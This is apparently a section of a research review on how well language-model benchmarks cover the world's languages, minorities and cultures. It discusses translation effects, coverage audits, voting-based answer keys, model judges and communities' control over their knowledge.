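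Questions also change in difficulty when translated. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) estimated difficulty separately in each language, using about 100 models. On a sample of Global MMLU, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.52, so a question's difficulty in one language only moderately predicts its difficulty in another. If these changes were random, they would largely cancel out in an average. But difficulty was more stable in science than in other subjects, and science makes up a much larger share of the general questions than of the local ones, so translation may affect the two groups differently.

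The formula itself can also produce a positive KnowledgeGap. In the formula, weak language ability lowers θ by the same amount for easy and hard questions. Suppose instead that a model understands every question in English but only 70% in Telugu, whatever the subject. It knows 80% of the general facts and 30% of the local ones in both languages, and it guesses among four options when it doesn't know the answer.

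| Questions | Score in English | Score in Telugu | Approximate gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 85.0% | 67.0% | −1.03 |
| Local | 47.5% | 40.8% | −0.27 |

KnowledgeGap is −0.27 − (−1.03) = +0.76, close to the reported averages, although this model has no advantage in recalling local facts in Telugu. This happens because local questions are harder for the model, so it has fewer correct answers to lose. A positive KnowledgeGap is therefore weak evidence of such an advantage when LocalGap is negative.

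A positive LocalGap is harder to dismiss, because the formula cannot give a higher ability for a lower score on the same questions. LocalGap was positive on average in Chinese and French, and the four commercial models had a positive LocalGap in most languages. Meaning lost in the English versions could still account for some of these positive results.

The best evidence for a real advantage comes from comparing models by where they were developed. On Chinese local questions, models from China had a LocalGap of +1.07, compared with +0.28 for the others. Their GlobalGap was only slightly better, at −0.37 compared with −0.46, so better Chinese in general explains little of the difference. Translation doesn't explain it either, because every model answered the same questions. On French questions, French models also had a higher LocalGap than the others, though by a smaller margin, and almost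 the same GlobalGap. These models probably learned more about their own countries from text in their own languages, and can't fully use that knowledge in English. But the comparison covers only six Chinese and three French models, and both languages have plenty of text.

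## Which languages and communities still have no adequate test?

Most of the world's languages have no test at all, and many of the rest have only a translated one. Two surveys from 2026 measure this coverage, one by language and the other by country, so neither can detect a minority that shares both its language and its country with a larger group.

### How many languages have a test

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. Many benchmarks bundle older datasets, so the team also listed the 242 separate datasets inside them. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted each dataset's languages, tasks and origin from the papers, and people checked the results. The datasets cover 219 languages.

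Low-resource languages are underrepresented among the 219 languages. The two classes with the least data in Joshi and colleagues' classification make up 97% of all the languages classified, but only 65% of the 219.

| Class | Languages in the classification | Languages in the audited datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (least data) | 2,191 | 67 |
| 1 | 222 | 76 |
| 2 | 19 | 17 |
| 3 | 28 | 28 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 |
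| 5 (most data) | 7 | 10 |

About 3% of the class 0 languages appear in any of the datasets. (The audit has more languages in classes 4 and 5 than the classification does, probably because it counts some varieties separately.)

An April 2026 draft by Uppadhyay and colleagues also gives the number of dataset-language pairs in each region. A dataset in ten languages counts as ten pairs.

| Region | Languages | Pairs | Pairs per language |
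|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 6 | 133 | 22.2 |
| Europe | 45 | 695 | 15.4 |
| South Asia | 43 | 636 | 14.8 |
| Southeast Asia | 22 | 211 | 9.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | 543 | 8.8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 14 | 121 | 8.6 |
| Central Asia | 9 | 60 | 6.7 |
| Oceania | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Americas | 14 | 23 | 1.6 |

The 14 languages of the Americas are probably mostly Indigenous. Spanish cannot be one of them, because it appears in at least 19 datasets, which would leave at most four language-dataset pairs for the other 13 languages. The audit found two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages. According to the paper, the Oceanic branch of the Austronesian family is entirely absent, so either those two languages belong to other families or one of the statements is wrong.

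A language with little available text can still have many tests. Swahili, which Singh and colleagues class as low-resource, appears in at least 19 datasets, as do Spanish and Chinese. Much of Africa's total comes from collections that researchers built specifically for African languages, such as AfroBench and IrokoBench.

A language missing from the audit may still have a test, because the audit's 51 benchmarks are only a sample. Wu and colleagues had already surveyed more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks from 2021 to 2024. The audit omits Global PIQA and AmericasNLI, a test in Indigenous languages of the Americas that the paper mentions elsewhere. At least 15 of the 51 benchmarks are specifically for Indian languages, so South Asia's high total partly reflects what a team in India chose to include.

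#### A wrong percentage

According to the paper's abstract, 36% of the languages appear in only one benchmark. The text gives 48 of the 219 languages, "(37%)", as appearing in only one dataset, but 48 is 22% of 219. The April draft's text lists 82 languages (37%) in only one benchmark, while its chart shows 48 (22%) in only one dataset. The later version seems to combine the new count of 48 with the old 37%.

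The correct share of languages with only one dataset is therefore 22%. For these 48 languages, the collection has no second dataset to check a result against.

### What the existing tests cover

The ten languages in class 5 have tests for a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three. In class 0, more than half of the pairs test either translation or classifying texts, for instance as positive or negative. Coding, safety and following instructions each account for about 1%. A developer may therefore be able to check whether a model translates into one of these languages, but not whether it refuses dangerous requests in that language.

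The paper reports roughly 25 safety pairs across all languages. This looks like another mistake, since the percentages in the April draft imply about 100, with about 25 in class 5 alone. The conclusion still holds, because the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 have only about 20 of these pairs in total.

Translations from English make up 56% of all dataset-language pairs but only 35% of datasets, because a translated dataset covers about 16 languages on average and an original one about seven. The 56% figure is the better guide to what speakers of a given language will find. Class 0 languages have the lowest share of natively written data, at about 20%, compared with about 40% in class 5.

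Contamination does the most harm where there are few tests. If a language has only one dataset and a model has trained on it, there is no sound evidence left of how well the model handles that language. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked nine datasets for contamination using STAMP, which compares a model's performance on the original items with its performance on nine paraphrases of each. A model that has memorised the originals should do better on them.

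The method flagged 45.5% of model-language combinations for MGSM, the translated school mathematics test from 2022, compared with 1.0% for INCLUDE and none for MILU. The low figures are encouraging, but they are less reliable for low-resource languages because a language model wrote the paraphrases. If the model writes a language badly, the comparison may fail to detect memorisation in that language.

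### Which countries have documented data

*AtlasNLP*, published in August 2026, counts datasets by country and includes training data as well as tests. Its main collection has 13,462 records, each for a paper that introduced, extended or compiled a dataset. The papers come from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology research. *AtlasNLP* used language models to search the papers for the country that the data represents, such as the one where the participants live, and used the dataset makers' affiliations to determine the country where they work.

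Explicit links to a represented country appear in 18.2% of the records, and 39 of 197 countries have no such links. The United States, China, India, Britain and Germany account for 36.4% of the links, while 121 countries have ten records or fewer. When the countries are paired with 30 kinds of task, 79.2% of the pairs have no records.

The 39 countries with no datasets assigned to them may still have data, because the researchers could not assign a country to 74% of the records, even with indirect clues. A dataset of Jamaican writing described only as "English", for example, would not count for Jamaica. The problem is probably worst for English, which appears in 70.7% of the records without a country and 49.9% of those with an explicit one. The archive also leaves out datasets that exist only on government portals or sharing sites such as Hugging Face.

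*AtlasNLP* also includes a second collection, for which contributors from several countries searched by hand beyond the archive. They found datasets explicitly linked to 192 of the 197 countries, so at least 34 of the 39 countries with no record in the main collection have some data. But that may be only one dataset per country, and it may be a plain collection of text rather than a test.

Much of the data about a country is made elsewhere. The table shows how many records about each country have at least one maker at an institution there.

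| Country represented | Records | Share with a domestic institution |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 28 | 78.6% |
| China | 364 | 74.7% |
| United States | 620 | 59.7% |
| India | 227 | 53.7% |
| Brazil | 70 | 38.6% |
| Nigeria | 37 | 21.6% |
| Russia | 50 | 14.0% |
| Egypt | 55 | 10.9% |

In 63% of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, fewer than half of the records about the country involved an institution there. Local people may still have made some of the other datasets, since an Egyptian researcher at a German university counts for Germany. A dataset from abroad can also be very good. But if only six of the 55 records about Egypt involve an Egyptian institution, people in Egypt have had little formal say in what the other 49 contain.

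### Minorities within a language and a country

The United States has more records in *AtlasNLP* than any other country, and English is the best-resourced language. African Americans therefore seem well covered by both country and language, regardless of what the datasets contain. *AtlasNLP* warns that countries are not the same as cultures or ethnic groups, and advises dataset makers to state which population their data represents. Without that information, the only way to find out that a group is missing is to read the questions, as annotators did for MMLU.

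Regional cultures within one language are equally hard to count. The French test CARTE showed a gap of twelve points between regions of France. *AmharicStoryQA* (Azime, Angamo and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar differences in Ethiopia, using a test built from folktales.

1. They took stories from nine regions from a website that publishes them in Amharic and English.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote five questions about each English story, with one correct answer and three wrong ones. One wrong answer fits general knowledge of the world, so a model that has not followed the story may pick it.
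3. Three people rated the questions, and experienced translators put them into Amharic.
4. A program scored the translations, and people inspected those with low scores.

The paper gives the number of stories as 244 in one place and 224 in another. The question counts match 244, since the 571 training questions and 649 test questions total 1,220, and each story has five.

#### What the Ethiopian stories show

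The table gives the multiple-choice scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, before and after training on the questions in both languages. Guessing would score 25%.

| Llama 3.1 8B | English story and instructions | Amharic story, English instructions | Amharic story and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 70.1% | 38.3% |
| After training | 99.8% | 80.2% | 78.7% |

The original model answered nearly every question correctly when tested in English, including those on stories from Afar about camel herding and cattle theft, so unfamiliar culture is very unlikely to explain its lower scores in Amharic. Changing only the instructions from English to Amharic lowered its score by 32 points, so it probably had trouble interpreting the Amharic instructions.

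Training raised the score by 40 points with Amharic instructions but by only 10 with English ones. Even the 10-point gain may overstate what the model learned about Amharic. Azime and colleagues split the material by question, and neither set size (571 or 649) is a multiple of five, the number of questions per story. At least one story, and probably many, therefore supplied questions for both training and testing.

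The regional differences are also less certain than the paper suggests. On the English stories, the scores of an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, varied by up to nearly 20 points between regions, while the multiple-choice scores of the larger Gemma 3 27B stayed fairly stable. Azime and colleagues conclude that cultural variation within a language affects how well models understand stories. But the 649 questions cover nine regions, an average of 72 per region. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error for one region is 5.4 points, so the highest and lowest scores among nine equally difficult regions would typically differ by about 16 points by chance. Story length also varies by region, which could affect scores independently of culture.

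The test is also limited because its stories are in Amharic. About a fifth of them come from the Amhara region, where Amharic is the main language, but many others come from regions whose peoples have their own languages, such as Tigrinya in Tigray. The test can show whether a model follows an Afar story in Amharic, but not how well the model would work for someone who speaks only Afar. A survey by language would count that story as Amharic and a survey by country would count it as Ethiopian, so the Afar people would appear in neither.

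### Peoples in several states and languages that people rarely write

Somalis live in eastern Ethiopia as well as in Somalia and other neighbouring countries. A count by country splits data about them among several states and puts Ethiopian Somalis in the same total as Amharic speakers. A count by language keeps Somalis together but hides differences in the laws they live under and the schools they attend. Country counts may also leave out such peoples entirely, because *AtlasNLP* does not assign a dataset to a country when its language points to several.

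Written tests are of little use for a language that most of its speakers never write. Those speakers need a model that understands speech, which written questions don't measure. The languages that most need speech tests have almost none. In the April draft by Uppadhyay and colleagues, speech makes up about 3% of the pairs in class 0, the group of languages with virtually no text. That is roughly five pairs for 67 languages.

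Some organisations have started to work directly with such communities. Karya, an Indian organisation that produces and evaluates language data, says on its page *LLM evaluation for Microsoft* that it worked with the Bhil people to help build a language system for Bhili, a tribal language with millions of speakers in western and central India. The system is now part of two national platforms, but independent developers would still need a public test to compare their models in Bhili.

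Karya also worked with Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project on a community-driven evaluation of models in 11 languages. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues present it as the first large-scale evaluation of this kind for India. Uppadhyay and colleagues consider such efforts rare. Tests that an Indigenous people designed for its own purposes seem to be even rarer. In the audit, the Americas had the smallest share of data annotated by native speakers.

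### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that leading AI companies endorsed two voluntary promises, one to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI and the other to strengthen the testing of AI systems across languages and cultures. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, the testing promise includes working with governments and local organisations on datasets and benchmarks for under-represented languages.

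In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues call the promise on multilingual testing the first of its kind, but point out that it is not binding. Its effect therefore depends on what the companies do.

Karya reports that it is evaluating chatbots in real-life Indian settings in partnership with Anthropic. Gibson (2026) reports in *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language* that 60 signatories from the AI industry and beyond announced in September 2026 that they want to provide safe and effective AI services in the languages people speak. Their five-year goal concerns an estimated 3.4 billion people. The signatories will need tests in those languages to know whether the services work.

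The Microsoft audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues examined what developers reported about 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. About a third of the releases included no multilingual test results, and only four reported any safety testing in several languages. The most popular multilingual tests, INCLUDE, MGSM and the translation test FLORES-200, each appeared in only four of the 23 reports. Developers almost never used AfroBench, IrokoBench or MILU.

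Some of the companies that made the promise report their multilingual testing poorly. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists Sarvam and BharatGen among the participants. Uppadhyay and colleagues found little published evidence of multilingual testing for BharatGen's model. Sarvam trained its model on 22 Indian languages but mainly reported results on its own new test, with a language model judging the answers.

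The audit combines releases from three years, so it can't show whether the promise has changed anything. The next global summit will be in Geneva in 2027, according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. Repeating the count for models released between the two summits would show whether companies have begun to use the tests that local researchers have already built.

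## Can a set of questions with fixed answers stand for a culture?

More tests in more languages will help only if the tests measure what their users think they measure. Most of the culture-specific tests described above are sets of questions with fixed answers. Critics from anthropology, linguistics and programme evaluation argue that such a set cannot represent a culture, however many countries it covers. Some communities also object to outsiders compiling these sets.

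### One correct answer

SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that OpenAI released in 2024, has stricter rules about fixed answers than most benchmarks. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for its 4,326 questions, all in English. Each question must have a "single, indisputable answer" that will not change over time, and the writer must link to a supporting web page. A second person, who has not seen the answer, must arrive at the same one, and the two must cite at least two different websites between them. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

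These rules exclude anything that is not online and anything on which the sources disagree. *Whose Facts Count?*, the September 2026 study that also counted the languages on Chatbot Arena, illustrates this with a question about the founding year of Sonsón, a municipality in Colombia. An official record settles the year, but people may tell other histories of the place, some beginning before the municipality existed, and these do not fit the question.

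The study also found that SimpleQA covers less of the world than a count of countries suggests. The study links 362 questions (8.4%) to the Global South. Of these, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those, almost a third of the Global South total, ask for the founding date of a municipality. Without the Colombian questions, the share linked to the Global South falls to 5.4%.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had already reported this cluster in *SimpleQA Verified* and counted 119 questions in it, so the finding is solid. *Whose Facts Count?* traces the questions to a single contributor. That is likely but must be an inference, because Haas and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not release identifiers for the writers. They suspect the writers' incentives were to blame. A writer who had found a type of question that models get wrong could repeat it for the next town.

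#### Problems with the audit's scores

The rest of the audit is less reliable. It scores every question from 0 to 2 on six dimensions, with higher scores meaning greater cultural narrowness, and a program did most of the scoring. The program gave all 4,326 questions a 1 on access to evidence. The rubric defines a 1 as "Primarily English; alternatives exist" and reserves a 2 for questions answerable only from English archives. But the abstract states that every question requires English-language sources, which would be a 2.

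The study defends the score on the grounds that the questions are in English and 99% of the cited links lead to English-language pages. But the links show only where the question writers looked. The founding dates of Colombian towns are surely in Spanish records too, and 72 of the links go to Spanish Wikipedia.

For the study's main comparison, the researchers wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions to show that the rubric can recognise inclusive questions. Their total scores averaged 0.64, compared with 1.78 for SimpleQA. Access to evidence accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point difference, because every SimpleQA question scored 1 on it and every new question scored 0. The remaining 0.14 could easily be chance, since the standard error for the 50 questions is about 0.13.

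The program made the opposite mistake when it scored questions on whether they demand a single answer. It gave 76% of them a 0, although SimpleQA's rules require every question to have exactly one answer. The study also reports an average total of 0.83 for questions about the Global North, which is impossible if every question scores at least 1. Because of these errors, the scores are not useful evidence, though the counts of Colombian questions are.

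#### The case for fixed answers

Wei and colleagues can reply that they never presented SimpleQA as a test of culture. They state that it measures factuality only for short questions with one verifiable answer. Strict rules about sources can also be useful. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test in which Wikipedia must support every answer, so that the test measures how well models recall text they have probably seen. This is a sensible way to test memory, but it can't reveal gaps in a model's knowledge that come from gaps in Wikipedia.

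The objection also combines two rules that test-makers can separate. *MSQA* (2026) applies SimpleQA's format to local knowledge in 11 languages, using sources in those languages. This removes the dependence on English but still allows only one answer per question. BLEnD uses residents' answers instead of written sources and accepts several answers per question. A test with fixed answers can therefore include oral knowledge. Contested knowledge is harder to include, although test-makers can ask which accounts of an event exist and who tells them.

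### Knowing facts and behaving appropriately

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, object to treating culture as a collection of facts. Drawing on linguistics and anthropology, they argue that people create culture through their dealings with one another. In one example, a Latina student in the United States speaks to a rival in Spanish, and the rival replies that her Spanish isn't good enough. The two are disputing who counts as Mexican, and a quiz about Mexican food or holidays would not test whether a model understands that dispute.

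They also warn that statements about a group often reflect its reputation. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that go back to the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities. A test built from such statements would reward a model for knowing the stereotype.

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka what they look for when they judge how AI portrays their own culture. The participants wrote prompts for an image generator, commented on the results and discussed them in four-hour workshops. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink reports that an eye closed, while a thick one explains what the wink meant.

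The study's participants cared about accuracy, such as whether Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower looked right, but they also had other concerns. Sri Lankans noticed that the pictures of their island never had beaches. A Pakistani participant objected that women were shown wearing jewellery at the Press Club, where women go to protest. Another disliked that every man in the pictures had a beard, because this suggested a Western stereotype. The study is small and concerns images, but written answers could have the same problems.

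#### Evidence from written answers

Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, tested how models respond when Arabic speakers ask for advice or opinions on sensitive subjects such as family and religion. Native speakers from five countries rated six models' answers to 1,623 prompts from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate) and explained each rating. Google's Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic, had almost the same average rating, but their answers had different faults.

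| | Gemini 3.1 | Fanar 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Low ratings that cite secular or Western framing | 28% | 6% |
| Low ratings that cite errors of fact or scripture | 6% | 29% |

Raters marked Gemini down for presenting matters they considered settled as open questions. They marked Fanar down for misquoting the Quran and inventing hadith, which are reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds. The tie may be unfair to Fanar, because 63% of the prompts came from logs of Fanar's own website, where users had flagged its answers as inappropriate. The difference in the models' faults is more informative than the tie. A single instruction to answer from Arab cultural norms raised Gemini's score to 4.57, according to a program trained on the human ratings. Gemini evidently had much of the relevant information but needed an instruction specifying whose norms to apply.

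Other studies also find a gap between knowledge and behaviour. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) found almost no correlation between what models knew about a culture and how respectfully they answered. Respect scores were about the same whether models got over 80% or under 20% of the factual questions right. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test with health questions, found that models rarely took account of non-Western norms that users signalled, even when the prompt spelled them out.

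In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model picked the right meaning of a culture-specific term from a list but mistranslated the term. Translations improved when models first listed and explained such terms. So at least part of the problem is that models fail to use knowledge they have.

Factual tests are still useful. Fanar's invented hadith are factual errors, and a test with an answer key could be used to check for them. Qadri and colleagues accept that simple tests suit matters such as the shape of a landmark. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing a particular product for a stated audience. For instance, a test could check whether a shopping assistant avoids buying food that breaks its user's religious rules. Such a test can have fixed answers and still measure behaviour that matters to users.

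### Countries and majority votes

Zhou and colleagues surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality to distinguish cultures. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* names six benchmarks that do this. One of them, SeaExam, even puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. People from the same country often find each other's customs unfamiliar. In Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani workshop, a participant from Skardu described celebrating Nauroz with ten days of festivities and egg contests. Another celebrated it with music and sport, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi.

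Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, measured regional differences in India. They put 611 questions about everyday life to five people in each of five regions, and accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five gave it. They dropped 96 questions that had no accepted answer in any region. Regions differed on harvest festival games, for example. South India's answer was *jallikattu*, in which people try to hold on to a bull, and Central India's was kite flying.

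According to the paper's abstract, all regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions. This is 52 of the 132 questions for which every region had an answer, out of the 515 that remained. The matching was also strict, so "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers about festive clothing, and "jewelry" and "bangles" as different gifts for new parents. With only five people per region, some of the differences may also be due to chance. Regional variation is certainly real, but it is probably smaller than the study found.

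#### How voting removes a minority's answers

Most answer keys depend on some form of vote, and an invented example shows what this does to a minority. In a certain country, 80% of people belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and the two have different customs on 100 subjects. A test-maker asks five randomly chosen residents about each subject, and everyone answers according to their own group's custom. The chance that at least four of the five belong to the majority is

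0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.74.

The table shows the expected answer keys under three rules.

| Rule | Only the majority's answer | Only the minority's answer | Both answers | Question dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer wins | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| At least four of five must agree | 74 | under 1 | 0 | 26 |
| Any resident's answer counts | 33 | under 1 | 67 | 0 |

Under the first rule, a member of the minority who answered truthfully would score 6% on a test of their own country. Asking more people makes this worse, because with 1,000 residents the majority's answer would win every vote. CulturalBench uses the second rule. BLEnD uses the third, which is much fairer to minority answers. But a model that knows only the majority's customs would still score almost 100% under the third rule, so even this rule gives developers no reason to teach the model minority customs.

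Agreeing closely with the majority can also look like expertise. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) scores people and models by how close their answers come to a group's most common answers. In certain subjects, some models came closer than the human respondents, but the paper warns that this does not mean these models know the culture better.

#### Recording disagreement

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* recommends that benchmarks record disputes and allow for several true answers. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell culture-specific norms from universal ones, partly meets this recommendation. It publishes all three annotators' votes on each of its 3,323 norms, with labels that reflect how the votes split. The votes were unanimous for 97.4% of the norms, but this overstates the agreement because annotators saw a proposed label before they voted, and the researchers kept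 a norm only if at least two of the three accepted it.

Published votes let others see where people disagree, but votes alone don't change what a model learns to answer. If answers were scored in proportion to their votes, a model would still score highest by always giving the most common one. Naming the group in the question works better. Madhusudan and colleagues asked models, for example, "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Eight leading models of late 2025 answered 13% to 21% of such questions fully correctly. Most of the other answers were partly right, and only 11% to 18% were wrong. When the question named no region, the models favoured answers from Central and North India.

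The best defence of country-level tests is that countries shape some kinds of knowledge. People in all five Indian regions agreed that tinted car windows are not allowed, as expected for a traffic rule. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* itself accepts the nation as one layer of identity among several. A single national answer is reasonable for questions about laws and school systems, but much less reasonable for questions about wedding customs.

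### Who judges open answers?

Open questions, unlike multiple-choice ones, let a model explain that customs differ. But judging the answers takes time. Altinisik and colleagues' raters spent about 25 minutes on the six answers to each prompt, or about 2,000 hours in total. Many researchers therefore use another language model as the judge, as OpenAI does for IndQA.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used a language model as a judge in several languages or in low-resource ones. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or with reference answers in at least one language, but not always in a language where a check was needed. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no such comparison, including three that judged low-resource languages such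 as Nepali and Yoruba. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

The studies that did check found problems. Model judges agreed less with people on answers with culturally specific details. GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Newer judges probably handle these languages better, but each one still has to be checked.

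A lenient judge can make the gap that a test is meant to measure look smaller. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions well in English and 40% in Yoruba, a gap of 40 points. If the judge is accurate in English but passes a quarter of the bad answers in Yoruba, the reported Yoruba score would be 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 55%, and the gap would shrink to 25 points.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps. In Madhusudan and colleagues' English-language study, a Gemini judge that had the residents' answers agreed with human judges on 87% to 88% of a sample, while the human judges agreed with each other on 97%. Altinisik and colleagues instead trained a judge on local people's ratings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the average human rating, even for models it had not seen in training. But predicting an average hides disagreement, as majority voting does, because ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have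 the same average as three ratings of 3.

People disagree about such answers too. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers from each country rated how culturally sensitive each item was. Their agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa, averaged only 0.50. On the prompts that most divided Altinisik and colleagues' raters, some gave a 1 and others a 5, and both groups gave coherent reasons, so no judge can agree with both.

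The review recommends checking the judge in every language, having people rate at least some of the answers, and recording who the raters are. It also advises using a simpler measure wherever one works as well. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) built a test from Igbo cultural sources and found that fluency in the language and knowledge of the culture were quite separate. They go further than the review, concluding that human evaluation should be the standard against which other methods are measured. Human evaluation is expensive for a language with few trained raters, which is a practical reason to keep some questions with fixed answers that anyone can check.

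### When a community wants to keep its knowledge

Many Indigenous peoples insist on deciding for themselves whether outsiders may collect their knowledge. Indigenous data governance is the set of rules by which a people controls who may collect, keep and use data about it. It is based on data sovereignty, which *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, describes as communities keeping ownership of their data and control over its use. One fear is that companies will train AI on cultural material and give nothing back. The Inuit partners in *IKTRACE* (2026), a project on how academic papers present Indigenous knowledge, also want control over how others who write about that knowledge portray their communities.

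These demands have a history, since according to *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), researchers have often asked communities for intensive labelling work without giving them proper recognition, payment or a say in the resulting models. The paper lists several attempts to do better, including the CARE Principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) and licences such as Kaitiakitanga, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) warns that a project that damages a community's trust may cause later projects to fail too.

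Benchmarks make the conflict sharper because researchers usually publish them. Publication lets others find mistakes, as users did with the Korean test KMMLU. It also lets anyone copy the questions into training data, which spoils the test and passes the knowledge on without the community's consent. Test questions do end up in training data. *Whose Facts Count?* quotes a system card from April 2026 in which Anthropic reports that most question-answer pairs from the CharXiv Reasoning test appear in the training data.

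Leaving out material whose owners object to its use can remove much of a test's content. Haas and colleagues removed questions from SimpleQA if the websites behind them had restricted AI companies' use of their pages, which cut the working set by 30%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. The owners of those websites could state their wishes in a file that web crawlers read, but a village has no such file for stories that a visitor has written down.

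A community could keep its test private and test models itself. But testing a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to the company, so the community would need a promise that the company won't store them or train on them. Outsiders also couldn't check the answer key. As a compromise, the community could publish a few sample questions and let an auditor it trusts check the rest. Ingimundarson and colleagues call for benchmarks that are written by native speakers, vetted by communities and audited for contamination, none of which requires putting every question online.

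The main argument against withholding everything is that models will answer questions about a people whether or not a test exists, and their mistakes are harder to prove without one. A community can limit the risk by using only knowledge that it already teaches to outsiders. If it still refuses, researchers should respect that decision and not count the missing test as a gap in their surveys.

### Which uses of a score hold up?

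An imperfect test can still expose a failure. Suppose ten of a test's 100 questions have wrong or disputed answers, and a model scores 60%. Even if all ten were wrongly marked against the model, it still missed 30 of the 90 sound questions. A score of 95% is less informative, because the test may leave out the minority's customs, its oral histories and every situation that calls for tact.

| Use of a score | Is it justified? |
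|---|---|
| To show that a model lacks facts most members of a group know | Yes, once members have checked a sample of the wrong answers |
| To choose between two models for similar questions | Yes, if the difference is larger than the margin of error |
| To track progress over time | Yes, if the questions have stayed out of the training data |
| To show that a model serves a minority within the group | Only if the minority has its own questions and its own score |
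| To show that a model gives appropriate advice | No, people from the group have to rate the advice |
| To certify that a model understands a culture | No |

A clinic choosing a chatbot for Hausa speakers, for example, could use a factual test to rule out the weakest models. It could then pay Hausa speakers from different towns and religious groups to rate the remaining models' advice.
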